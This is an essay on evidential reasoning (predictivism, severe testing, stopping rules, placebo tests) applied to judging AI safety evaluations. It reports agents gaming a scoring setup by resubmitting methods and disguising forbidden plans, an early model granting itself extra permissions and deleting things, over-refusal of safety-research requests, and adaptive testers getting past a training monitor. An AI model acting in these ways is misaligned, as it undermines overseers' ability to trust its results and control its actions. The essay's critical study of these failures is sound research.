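Data can support a hypothesis that somebody built to fit them, though the most extreme view denies this. Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that such data had no chance of refuting the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives Colin Howson's counterexample to the extreme view. Someone draws tickets from an urn many times, putting each one back, finds that 30% of the draws are black, and proposes that about 30% of the tickets are black. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it came straight from them.

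John Maynard Keynes took nearly the opposite view in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), calling the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and Keynes thought that this reason, not the timing, makes the hypothesis more credible. In Bayesian terms, the reason gives the hypothesis a higher prior. If Keynes is right, an evaluator who has already set a fair prior for the developer's method should give the method no extra credit because the developer predicted the results.

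Most philosophers now hold a position in between, which Dellsén calls weak predictivism. They think a successful prediction is a sign of something else that makes the hypothesis more credible, but they disagree about what that is.

Patrick Maher thinks successful predictions are evidence that the predictor has a reliable method. In his example from 1988, a spectator watches 99 coin tosses with no visible pattern, then lists the results and predicts heads on the hundredth. A forecaster writes down the same list of 100 before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust the forecaster's last entry more than the spectator's, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹. Marc Lange altered the example so that the tosses alternate between tails and heads. The spectator's prediction then seems about as good as the forecaster's, since anyone can see the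 pattern. For a safety technique, the nearest thing to a visible pattern is a well-understood reason why it works, and few techniques have one.

Roger White compares a theorist to an archer, whose hits reveal something about the archer's aim. A fit between theory and result is evidence of good aim unless the theorist built the theory to fit that result, which would explain the fit. White thinks this holds even for a fully informed observer, because nobody can be completely sure how reliable their own ways of assessing evidence are. On this view, a developer that correctly forecasts the size of the fall before training gives readers some reason to trust its understanding of the model.

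John Worrall looks at what the theory needed from the data. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp, but physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. Those bands support the completed theory only if there is independent reason to think that light is a wave. If the theory, using that wavelength, correctly predicts what happens with one slit, that result supports the wave theory itself. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall denies that it matters at all whether the theory or the evidence came first, and argues that his account explains Maher's and Lange's examples better than theirs do.

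The invented developer similarly has to set how heavily to reward honest reports. If it picks the setting with the lowest score on the test, that score is good evidence about which setting to use if the method works, but weaker evidence that the method works. If the same setting then reduces deception on a quite different test, with no further adjustment, that supports the method directly.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the trouble to noise. Because real data contain errors, even a true theory should not match them perfectly, and someone who adjusts a theory until it does has fitted the errors as well. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against this. One guard is the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a formula will predict new data:

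score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the formula) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. If a formula with three parameters reaches a log-likelihood of −50 and one with twelve reaches −44, their scores are −53 and −56. The simpler formula should predict better, although it fits the existing data less well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Hitchcock and Sober's example of two scientists with the same data. Penny builds a theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If they arrive at the same theory, or if readers can calculate both theories' scores, it doesn't matter that Penny predicted some of the data. But if readers can't see the theories or how the scientists made them, Penny's success is a sign that she didn't overfit.

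Readers of a safety report are usually in this position. A language model can have billions of adjustable numbers, and there is no agreed way to count k for a training method. So readers have to rely on the method's history, such as how many times the developer adjusted it after seeing the test results.

Dellsén argues, on the other side, that scientists who have predicted a result have a motive to distort the data, deliberately or not, that they lack if they form the hypothesis only afterwards. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered N-rays, a kind of radiation that does not exist, and more than 40 French scientists then reported seeing its effects. The argument is weaker for safety techniques, because a developer wants a low deception rate whether or not it predicted one.

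Lying about a prediction is serious on any of these views except perhaps Keynes's. *State of the field*, a survey by Heather Douglas and P. D. Magnus, describes a scientist who falsely claims to have predicted data that she already had. It cites Gardner's judgement that such a lie would be "akin to fabricating experimental results". Although her measurements are genuine, she has misled readers about how much they can infer from them.

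### Severe tests

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo holds in *Severe Testing* (2025) that data support a hypothesis only to the extent that they agree with it and the test was severe. A test's severity is the probability that the hypothesis would not have passed so well if it were false. Severity measures how well the test has probed the hypothesis, not how probable the hypothesis is.

A hypothesis built from the data can pass a severe test. In one of Mayo's examples, someone calculates the average exam score of a class and then claims that this is the average. The claim came from the data, but it could not have fitted them if it were false. The same is true of the developer's weakest claim, that the grader marked 1% of the reports as deceptive. But the claim about a general tendency could fit the data and still be false, because a developer that keeps adjusting until the score is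 low may well end up with a low score even if the tendency remains.

Discarding an unwelcome result is sometimes justified. In 1919 two expeditions photographed stars near the eclipsed sun to test Einstein's prediction that starlight passing the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds. One set of results disagreed, and the astronomers rejected it, saying that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends them by arguing that the claim of damage had itself passed a severe test, though the historical evidence is disputed. Likewise, an evaluator who drops a bad run because the grader broke down needs independent evidence of the breakdown, such as error logs.

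Searching through many results makes a test less severe. In 1959, Kish described a study that compared many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. It found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons some would probably have appeared by chance. Rubin (2025) explains that this kind of search increases the probability that a procedure passes a false hypothesis. Rubin also notes that a test with a low error rate is severe only if that error rate is relevant to the claim and the statistical assumptions behind it are approximately true.

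The statistician Richard Royall argued that the search doesn't affect the evidence. He relied on the law of likelihood, which Ian Hacking had put forward in 1965. According to this law, data favour one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much. The related likelihood principle holds that, within a given statistical model, the likelihoods of the data actually obtained contain all the evidence, so what the researcher would have done with different data is irrelevant.

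In *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018), Mayo discusses an example from Royall. Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck, turns over the top card and sees the ace of diamonds. This result would be certain if the deck contained 52 aces of diamonds and would have a 1 in 52 chance if the deck were normal, so the likelihood ratio favours the trick deck by 52 to 1. Any other card would have favoured a deck made up entirely of that card just as strongly. Mayo considers this no test at all, because a normal deck was certain to produce "strong evidence" that it was not normal.

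Royall accepts the ratio of 52. He distinguishes what data show from what people should believe or do. He thinks most people should still believe the deck is normal, because their prior probability for the trick deck was so low.

Suppose somebody gives a probability of 1% to the deck being 52 copies of a single card, with each card equally likely. A deck of 52 aces of diamonds then starts with a fifty-second of that 1%. By Bayes' rule, drawing the ace of diamonds raises its probability to the whole 1%, because the draw rules out every other trick deck. The probability that the deck is a trick deck of any kind is still 1%.

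### When the procedure is part of the evidence

The likelihood principle applies to the data a reader has, and readers of a published result seldom have everything the developer saw. Bayesians therefore treat the evidence as "this developer obtained and reported this result by this procedure". They ask how probable that whole event is under each explanation, so the procedure affects the likelihood.

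Arthur Eddington, who led one of the 1919 expeditions, illustrated why this matters with a story in *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939). A man who studies fish casts a net with a two-inch mesh, examines the catch and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. If he had caught ten fish at random with a very fine net, and all were longer than two inches, that catch would have been about 1,000 times as probable if no fish were small as if half were. With the coarse net, he would catch only long fish under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Similarly, if a developer publishes only its low deception scores, the published scores will be low whether or not its technique works.

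A matching instance can even be evidence against a hypothesis, depending on the procedure used to obtain it. I. J. Good showed this in 1967 in a reply to Carl Hempel's raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so if every matching instance supports a generalisation, a white shoe supports the claim about ravens. Good rejected the assumption that every matching instance gives support.

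He imagined two possible worlds, each with a million birds that aren't ravens. One also has 100 ravens, all black. The other has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. Somebody picks a bird at random from all the birds in our world, and it is a black raven. The chance of this is about 1 in 10,000 in the world where all ravens are black and about 1 in 1,000 in the other, so the black raven favours the world with the white raven by about ten to one. If the person had picked at random from the ravens alone, a black raven would have slightly favoured the world where all ravens are black.

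Hempel objected that the observation should be judged by itself, without this background information. An evaluator of an AI model can't do that, because someone has to decide which conversations to look at. Suppose the developer claims that its trained model always admits a failure. An evaluator picks one conversation at random and finds an admission of failure, which matches the claim. But the admission is about ten times as probable under a rival hypothesis in which the model fails ten times as often and hides one failure in a thousand. To test the claim, the evaluator should sample many of the failed tasks.

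### Twenty variants and one success

Suppose the developer can make variants of its training method that differ only in minor details, so that either all of them work or none do. Each variant has a 0.8 probability of passing the test if they work and a 0.05 probability if they don't, and the results are otherwise independent.

If the developer plans one test of one variant and would have reported either outcome, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.05 = 16. An evaluator who gave the method a 0.3 probability of working before the test would now give it 0.87.

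Now suppose that the developer tries twenty variants and reports one that passed, without mentioning the other results. The chance that twenty useless variants all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so at least one would pass 64% of the time. If the variants work, at least one would pass almost every time. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1 / 0.64, or 1.6, and the evaluator's probability rises only from 0.3 to 0.40.

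| Variants tried | Chance of a pass to report if the method works | Chance if it is useless | Likelihood ratio | Severity against "useless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.95 |
| 5 | over 0.99 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 0.77 |
| 20 | over 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| 60 | over 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

The last column gives the probability that a useless method would have produced no pass to report. This is the severity with which the claim "the method works" has passed its test. Bayesians and error statisticians (Mayo's term for people who judge evidence by how often a procedure leads to error) would therefore both discount the selective report, for much the same reason.

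Readers often don't know how many variants the developer tried. If an evaluator thinks there is a one in ten chance that a reported single test was the best of twenty, the likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 7.5. If the chance is one in two, it falls to 2.6. So even when a developer did run a single planned test, the result is much weaker evidence to readers unless the developer can prove that it did so, for instance with a plan published beforehand.

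Disclosing all twenty results can change the conclusion completely. Twenty working variants should produce about sixteen passes and twenty useless ones about one. With k passes the likelihood ratio is:

(0.8 / 0.05)ᵏ × (0.2 / 0.95)²⁰⁻ᵏ

Eight or more passes favour the method, and seven or fewer count against it. With only one pass, the ratio is about 1 to 450 billion. That figure can't be taken literally, because the variants would never be as independent as the calculation assumes, but the nineteen failures clearly outweigh the one pass that the developer might have announced as a success. Together, the twenty results are strong evidence that the method is useless.

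The answer is different if the twenty variants are separate ideas, of which at most one works. One variant's failure is then not direct evidence against another. Useless variants would produce one pass in twenty on average, and the likelihood ratio between "one of them works" and "none works" is 1. But if one of them does work, the variant that passed now has a 0.8 chance of being the one, up from 0.05.

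In this case the developer has found the right variant to test again. If the evaluator initially thought it equally likely that one variant works and that none does, the probability that the passing variant works is now 0.4. If it also passes a planned test on fresh conversations, that probability rises to 0.91. Selecting a variant by trial and error does no harm as long as the developer treats the first pass as a reason to run another test and reports both tests.

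### Stopping rules

Bayesians and error statisticians can still disagree when the developer discloses everything. Suppose that, on a harder test, the model misleads the user half the time before training and in 3 of 12 conversations afterwards. An error statistician would ask how often a result at least this favourable would occur if the training had done nothing, which depends on when the developer planned to stop testing.

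If it planned to run 12 conversations, the answer is 7.3%. If it planned to continue until the third deceptive report, which came in the twelfth conversation, the answer is 3.3%. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if this figure is below 5%, so the same 12 conversations are significant only under the second plan.

For a Bayesian, the plan makes no difference. If θ is the model's true rate of deception, the probability of the result is proportional to θ³(1 − θ)⁹ under both plans. The constant of proportionality differs between the plans, but it cancels out of every likelihood ratio. Under either plan, the result is 4.8 times as probable if the true rate is 25% as if it is still 50%.

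Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage concluded in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research* (1963) that researchers may collect data until they have proved their point or run out of time, money or patience, and that stopping at such a point does not change what the data show. Defenders of this view find it absurd that a developer's private intentions could change the meaning of 12 conversations that everyone can read.

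Error statisticians reply that researchers who can stop at any time can nearly always find a point at which the results look favourable. Peter Armitage, C. K. McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated in 1969 what happens if researchers repeat an ordinary 5% significance test as the data accumulate and stop at the first significant result. With ten checks, an ineffective treatment passes 19% of the time. With no limit on the number of checks, it is certain to pass eventually.

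Likelihood ratios are harder to manipulate in this way. If the developer fixes both hypotheses in advance, a useless method has at most a 1 in 16 chance of ever producing a ratio of 16 in favour of the hypothesis that it works, however long the test continues. This limit does not hold if the developer chooses the favoured hypothesis after seeing the data, as with the trick deck. In a discussion with Savage published in 1962, Armitage also pointed out that a Bayesian who uses a common type of flat prior can become 95% sure of a range that excludes the true value, simply by continuing the test until that happens.

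Mayo's 2025 paper is largely a reply to Noah van Dongen, Jan Sprenger and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who agree that severity matters but want to define it in Bayesian terms. They accept that the severity of a test doesn't change how a Bayesian assesses the evidence after an experiment. Mayo thinks this defeats the purpose of severity, and recommends that people who use likelihood ratios as tests also report how severely the claim has passed. A developer could easily satisfy both sides by publishing every conversation and the rule it used to decide when to stop testing.

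The two sides also treat twenty disclosed variants differently. Error statisticians typically require a stronger result from each variant, for example by dividing the 5% significance threshold by twenty. Bayesians count the failures directly or, if the variants are unrelated, give each one a lower prior.

Neither the error statistician nor the Bayesian would treat a published result as if it came from a single planned batch if the developer had discarded data to get it. Suppose the training did nothing, and the developer runs up to ten batches of 12 conversations, stops when one contains no more than three deceptive reports, and publishes only that batch. Each batch has a 7.3% chance of meeting that threshold, so the error statistician would put the chance of a misleading publication at 53%. For the Bayesian, the likelihood ratio for a true deception rate of 25% against 50% falls from 8.9,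 for a single planned batch, to 1.9. The developer could describe this procedure as "testing until the result was clear", but the same description would fit one long test with every conversation published. An evaluator therefore needs to ask whether the developer ran any conversations that it did not publish.

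## Controlled comparisons and placebo tests

Even if the hypothetical developer publishes every conversation and the plan it followed, so that selective reporting isn't a concern, readers can't tell whether the new training caused the fall from 20% to 1%. To find out, the developer can run a controlled comparison. It makes two copies of the model from before the new training, gives both every other planned change, gives only one the new training, and tests both with the same settings and grader. Anything that happened to both copies can't explain a difference between them.

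Unlike two patients in a medical trial, two copies of a model start out identical. But training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so each side of the comparison needs several runs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, for example, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods for small language models, including methods that make a model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with users who are wrong. To see which parts of the agents' working environment mattered, they removed some parts and ran the search again. With everything available, the best method closed 23% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. Without the internet, but with a literature review prepared beforehand, the figure was 29%. Each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs of the same setup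 differed by more than the setups did, so the results don't show that internet access made the agents worse.

The same study has a better comparison, in which thirty runs started from an experienced researcher's idea and thirty did not. The two groups performed about equally well. With that many runs in each group, this is real evidence that the starting ideas made little difference.

A controlled comparison with enough runs addresses two of the seven rival explanations: chance and another cause present at the same time. The other five may still explain the result. Evaluation awareness is a particular concern in comparisons such as OpenAI's tests of deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts.

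Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives a parallel from biology. A paper claims that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it than untreated ones. The comparison may be sound, but cells can also contain less of a protein because they break it down faster. Showing that a treatment had an effect is easier than showing that it worked as its designers intended.

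### Placebos

In a placebo test, researchers remove whatever is supposed to make a technique work and check whether the results still fit the technique's design. If they do, that fit is probable even when the technique can't be working, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The best-known placebo tests in AI research concern interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a neural network. An early target was the saliency map, a heat map that marks the pixels that most influenced an image classifier. The simplest kind shows, for each pixel, how much the classifier's score for "dog" would change if that pixel changed slightly. People often judged these maps by eye, so a method seemed to work if its map highlighted the dog.

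Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried two placebos in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they replaced a trained classifier's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, with random numbers, working layer by layer from the output downwards. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could memorise over 95% of them but did no better than guessing on new images. A map that explains what the classifier has learned should change a lot in both cases. Simple gradient maps did change. Maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation barely changed as the upper layers became random, and still showed crisp outlines of the object. These outlines carried information about the photograph but almost none about the classifier, since an edge detector, which uses no classifier, produces similar pictures.

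Passing such a test proves much less than failing it. Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative, noise-like maps easily score well on these tests, because noise made for one network is very different from noise made for another. They also showed that randomising a network from the top down leaves some of its activity intact, so a map can change little without being faulty.

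Safety researchers have more at stake in sparse autoencoders. Inside a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild x from a few entries in a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction from the dictionary, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. Nearly all the f's are zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each direction, or latent, stands for one concept, so that an auditor could look for one that stands for deception. To score a latent automatically, a language model reads texts that activate it and writes a short explanation. A model then uses the explanation to predict which other texts will activate the latent. Researchers treat accurate predictions as a sign that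 the latent is interpretable.

The placebo here is a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. In many settings, the random models got interpretability scores similar to those of the trained models. A likely reason is that text itself has plenty of structure. A random network preserves information about which word it received, so a latent can respond reliably to one word, and "responds to this word" is an easy explanation to verify.

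*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the placebo to the autoencoder instead of the language model. The researchers used a trained transformer but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at finding given concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 at changing one attribute in the model's answers while leaving others unchanged. In a further test on artificial data with known features, the autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the features.

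If a developer counts any interpretability score above 0.85 as a match, then both the real autoencoder and the placebo produce one. A latent that responds to one word in a random network still describes something true about that network's activity, and a latent in a trained model may well track something the model learned. But the average score is poor evidence that it does, and a developer who wants to rely on a "deception" latent needs to test that latent directly against random directions.

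Placebos are less common for training techniques, but the hypothetical developer could easily run one. It could train a third copy of the model for just as long on the same conversations, but reward reports at random. Suppose deception falls from 20% to 12% with random rewards and to 1% with the real ones. Of the 19-point drop, 8 points would have come from extra training of any kind and 11 from the reward for honesty. Such an effect from extra training is plausible, since *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* describes a model that scored as safer for a while after training on nothing but its own answers. The developer would have to avoid a placebo that rewards reports contradicting the log, because this would teach the third copy to deceive and make the real technique look better than it is.

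One of Chen and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy comes close to a placebo. They allowed the agents any training data they could construct but only the simplest training objective, imitating example answers. That search tried more methods than any other but never closed more than 4.5% of the gap. When the agents could also train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, they reached 18.7%, and with no restrictions, 26.4%. More training on more examples was evidently not enough. Each figure again comes from a single search, but the differences between them are much larger than those between the working environments.

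### Better behaviour or better ability

A technique can also lower a deception score by making the model fail at fewer tasks, which leaves it fewer failures to hide. The developer can check for this by dividing deceptive reports by failed tasks. In the invented example, suppose the untrained model failed at 200 of its 500 tasks and hid 100 of those failures, or 50%. If the trained model hides 5 failures, its deception score is 1% regardless of how many tasks it fails. But it hides under 3% of its failures if it fails at 190 tasks, and still hides 50% if it fails at only 10.

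Few benchmarks allow such a simple calculation, so Richard Ren and colleagues looked for the problem by comparing many models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected the models' scores on standard tests of ability and used principal component analysis to find the weighted average that best captured the differences between models, which accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by this general score.

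On about half of the safety benchmarks, models' scores correlated strongly with their general capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, a well-known test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Two measures of model confidence gave very different results. The Brier score, which depends on both how often a model is right and how well it estimates its chance of being right, had a correlation above 0.9. Calibration alone, meaning whether a model is right 70% of the time when it says "70%", had a correlation of about 0.2. A developer could therefore report progress on "honest uncertainty" that was almost entirely progress in general knowledge. On some other tests, such as one for hazardous knowledge, more capable models scored as less safe.

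A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability isn't necessarily bad, since more capable models may really be more truthful. Ren and colleagues object that such a benchmark can't show that safety research achieved anything, because the score would have risen anyway as developers built larger models. A correlation across models is also weak evidence of what one technique did to one model. To find that out, the developer has to compare the abilities of the treated and untreated copies.

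Many safety benchmarks lack what *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a guide to the validity of AI tests, calls discriminant validity. A test has discriminant validity if it can tell apart things that should be distinct. The guide pairs this with convergent validity, which is agreement with other measures of the same thing. The MASK benchmark does better on discriminant validity because it separates honesty from accuracy.

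Later work has mostly looked for the opposite problem, a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues gave every trained model 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts that test whether a model follows exact instructions. They rejected a method if the trained model was clearly worse on any of the three. The methods they finally reported don't seem to have worked by making the models more capable. General knowledge held steady or rose in eight of ten cases, but instruction-following fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five.

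Chen and colleagues point out that each of those drops is small enough to be chance, because a test of this size can detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chance is a less likely explanation for all ten together. If the training had no effect on instruction-following, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. That figure assumes ten independent comparisons, but some of them share an untrained model, so the true probability is somewhat higher. The drop also suggests another rival explanation. One of the ten failures is prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in a document it is processing. A model that is worse at following instructions in general will also obey fewer hidden ones.

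### Scores that a bad model can earn

The next check is whether the score tracks the property that people care about. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), a set of recommendations based on the company's own experience, warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it." It describes the basic question of a safety test as whether the model did the right thing, given a specific input.

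Many tests measure something simpler, such as how often the model refuses. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* summarises Anthropic's main example. A model that refuses every question about suicide or self-harm may get an excellent refusal rate, but someone with suicidal thoughts may need an empathetic answer and help reaching other people. Ryan quotes the company's conclusion in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure."

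Chen and colleagues measured how large this distortion can be. In a side experiment, separate teams of agents tried to make a small model refuse disguised harmful requests, and each team's score came from a single public benchmark. Another check rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Choosing by benchmark score alone would have favored the rejected methods, which closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on HarmBench, compared with 29% for the accepted ones. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95% and 43%. In the worst case, the model helped with only 6% of harmless requests, when the check required at least 58%.

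A model can even score well by producing incoherent text, because such text contains nothing for a judge to mark down. Chen and colleagues therefore had to add a coherence check when they audited larger models.

Anthropic's remedy is to count both kinds of error, harmful help and needless refusal. It gives the same advice in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, where it also asks researchers to state exactly what counts as a pass or a fail. It recommends testing whole conversations, because a user can gradually lead a model to a harmful answer, and it fails the model on a conversation if any reply is inappropriate. That rule is sensible, but it makes scores depend on conversation length. A model with a 2% chance of a bad reply at each turn would fail about 10% of five-turn conversations, so a developer that used shorter conversations to test its next model could report an improvement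 even if that model was no safer.

Automated graders can also bias controlled comparisons. According to Business Standard, Anthropic notes that they may favour longer answers, or rate a harmful answer as safe because it includes a warning. Such errors largely cancel out if they affect both copies of a model equally. But safety training often teaches a model to add warnings, so the grader wrongly passes more of the trained copy's answers, which makes the technique look more effective than it is. Anthropic recommends checking graders against human experts, and in a controlled comparison the experts should check answers from both copies.

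Design choices that look minor also affect results. Ryan's examples are whether questions are multiple-choice and how the test arranges the options. Researchers can address this by reporting the result under every reasonable combination of design choices, as in a specification curve.

The most direct way to check whether a test score tracks behaviour is to compare it with behaviour in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of whether models respect warnings. Models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test underestimated their rate. But models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use. Such a score is more useful for choosing between two models than for predicting how often either will misbehave.

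### Keeping the test out of the training

Even a valid measure loses its value if the developer has trained the model to do well on it. Machine-learning researchers usually guard against this by dividing their data into three parts. They train on the first, compare versions on the second (the validation set), and save the third (the test set) for the end. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a procedure for safety problems with the same structure, in which audits and monitoring are the test set and the small tests that staff build to recreate a problem are the validation set.

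Anthropic also keeps public test questions out of the training data by searching for canary strings, which are unique markers that test-makers put in their files for this purpose. It doesn't build close copies of its alignment tests to train on. For subtle problems, it tries to find the cause before it changes anything. For example, earlier training had made models refuse too many requests about AI safety research, and staff traced this to an imbalance between training datasets that led models to refuse prompts written in a certain style. They confirmed that the style caused the refusals and corrected the imbalance without training on any AI safety research requests. The improvement on those requests is much better evidence than it would have been if staff had trained the model to accept them. Anthropic left some problems alone, such as models reporting wrongdoing on their own initiative,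 because it hadn't studied the causes well enough.

Anthropic also states two exceptions to its rule against training on a model's written reasoning. First, it filtered some training examples, taken from earlier models' transcripts, with tools that could read the reasoning. The second exception is the error that exposed reasoning to the scoring code, which affected only office work, a small set of science and mathematics tasks, and tasks that involve operating a computer through its graphical interface. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so neither can serve as an untreated comparison to show what it did to Mythos Preview.

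An early version of the model used by Anthropic's staff sometimes gave itself extra permissions or deleted things it shouldn't have. The worst cases occurred during real work inside the company rather than in tests. Anthropic then added training tasks that penalise such behaviour. It didn't adjust these tasks against any test or copy the settings where the problems had occurred, so it argues that any improvement in those settings must come from generalisation. That is reasonable if nothing else changed between the versions, but to confirm it, Anthropic would need to compare the model with a version trained without the new tasks.

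The three-part separation prevents the crudest kind of overfitting, but Anthropic gives no figure for the risk that remains. An audit is no longer a completely fresh test if it leads to a remedy and is then used to evaluate the remedied model. One such round weakens the test only slightly, but thirty might weaken it more seriously, so readers would benefit from knowing how many rounds there were.

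A held-out test can also overstate how well a technique works if the testers don't adapt to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), and most did much worse against testers who adapted to them than in their original evaluations. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a component of its own training monitor. When the tester had one attempt, every case of cheating in the trial still registered as a severe issue. When the tester could see the monitor's reasoning and try again, about 40% of the cases no longer registered as severe.

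### Sixteen hundred methods for ten failures

Chen and colleagues' main experiment combines most of these checks. It covers ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, prompt injection and inventing facts. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly read the earlier results, wrote down a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour and received a score. In total, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

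The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. One low share lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%.

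With so many attempts, the top score is bound to overstate how well the winning method works. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the winner is the best of roughly 150 scored methods for each failure. As a rough guide, if 150 methods each had a true success rate of 50% on 200 questions, and chance affected each score independently, the highest score would be about 59%. This is the same problem as with the twenty variants, on a larger scale, and the remedy is again a held-out test.

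The first such test used one benchmark per failure that the agents never saw. The method with the highest score on the other benchmarks beat the untrained model on this one in all ten cases, which would be very unlikely if the methods had no effect outside the tests they were developed on. For the second test, Chen and colleagues picked, from the leading few methods, the one with the best result on the held-out benchmark. They tested it with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents a scenario, plays it out with the model under test, and has a judge rate the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Nobody had used Petri to choose between the methods. The chosen method did better than no training for almost every failure, and the gains also held in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

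Some held-out benchmarks were closer to the originals than others. For deception, the agents worked on parts of MASK, and the held-out test was a different benchmark with different reasons to deceive. For power seeking, the held-out test was a new set of games from a benchmark the agents had already worked on. Chen and colleagues always deliberately chose a test of the same mechanism. For example, they regard lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and tested only the first. The results therefore support a claim such as "this training reduces lying under pressure, including in new situations", but they are much weaker evidence that it reduces a general tendency to deceive.

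The agents needed several benchmarks to improve on. When a team worked on prompt injection with only one, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (minus 12%). The three teams that each tried to improve refusals on a single benchmark scored 453 methods between them, and the winners' average change on unseen benchmarks was within 0.03 of zero. All of these methods would have looked successful in a controlled comparison on the original benchmark.

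For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down the rankings. Lower scores are safer.

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Tenth percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The two bottom-ranked methods serve as a kind of placebo. They trained the model for as long as the top-ranked methods did, but one made it significantly more deceptive and the other helped only slightly. So the safety gains from the top-ranked methods didn't come from training as such.

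The agents spent much of their effort moving from the middle of the ranking to first place, but this made almost no difference in the audit. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but so would a limit on how safe such small models can become, and Chen and colleagues don't claim to know which it is. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks it was developed on, while the winner's audit score moved only a little over a quarter of the way from 7.5 to the ideal score of 1. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and the audit is harsh because it records the worst moment in each conversation. Even so, the audit result falls well short of an 82% reduction in deception.

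The study also compares the agents with 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans tackled. But the agents could learn from around 150 scores, while the humans had none to learn from, so Chen and colleagues sensibly don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

Some agents cheated, and a monitor, itself a Claude model, flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted a method it had already tried, hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. The number of cheating attempts the monitor missed is unknown, and a monitor built on the same model as the agents may overlook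 the same things they do.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 ways of training an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best one produced a model that scored 65% on a Petri audit, close to the 72% scored by the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve the Petri score in this experiment, so the 65% is a development score and much weaker evidence than the Petri results for the small models.

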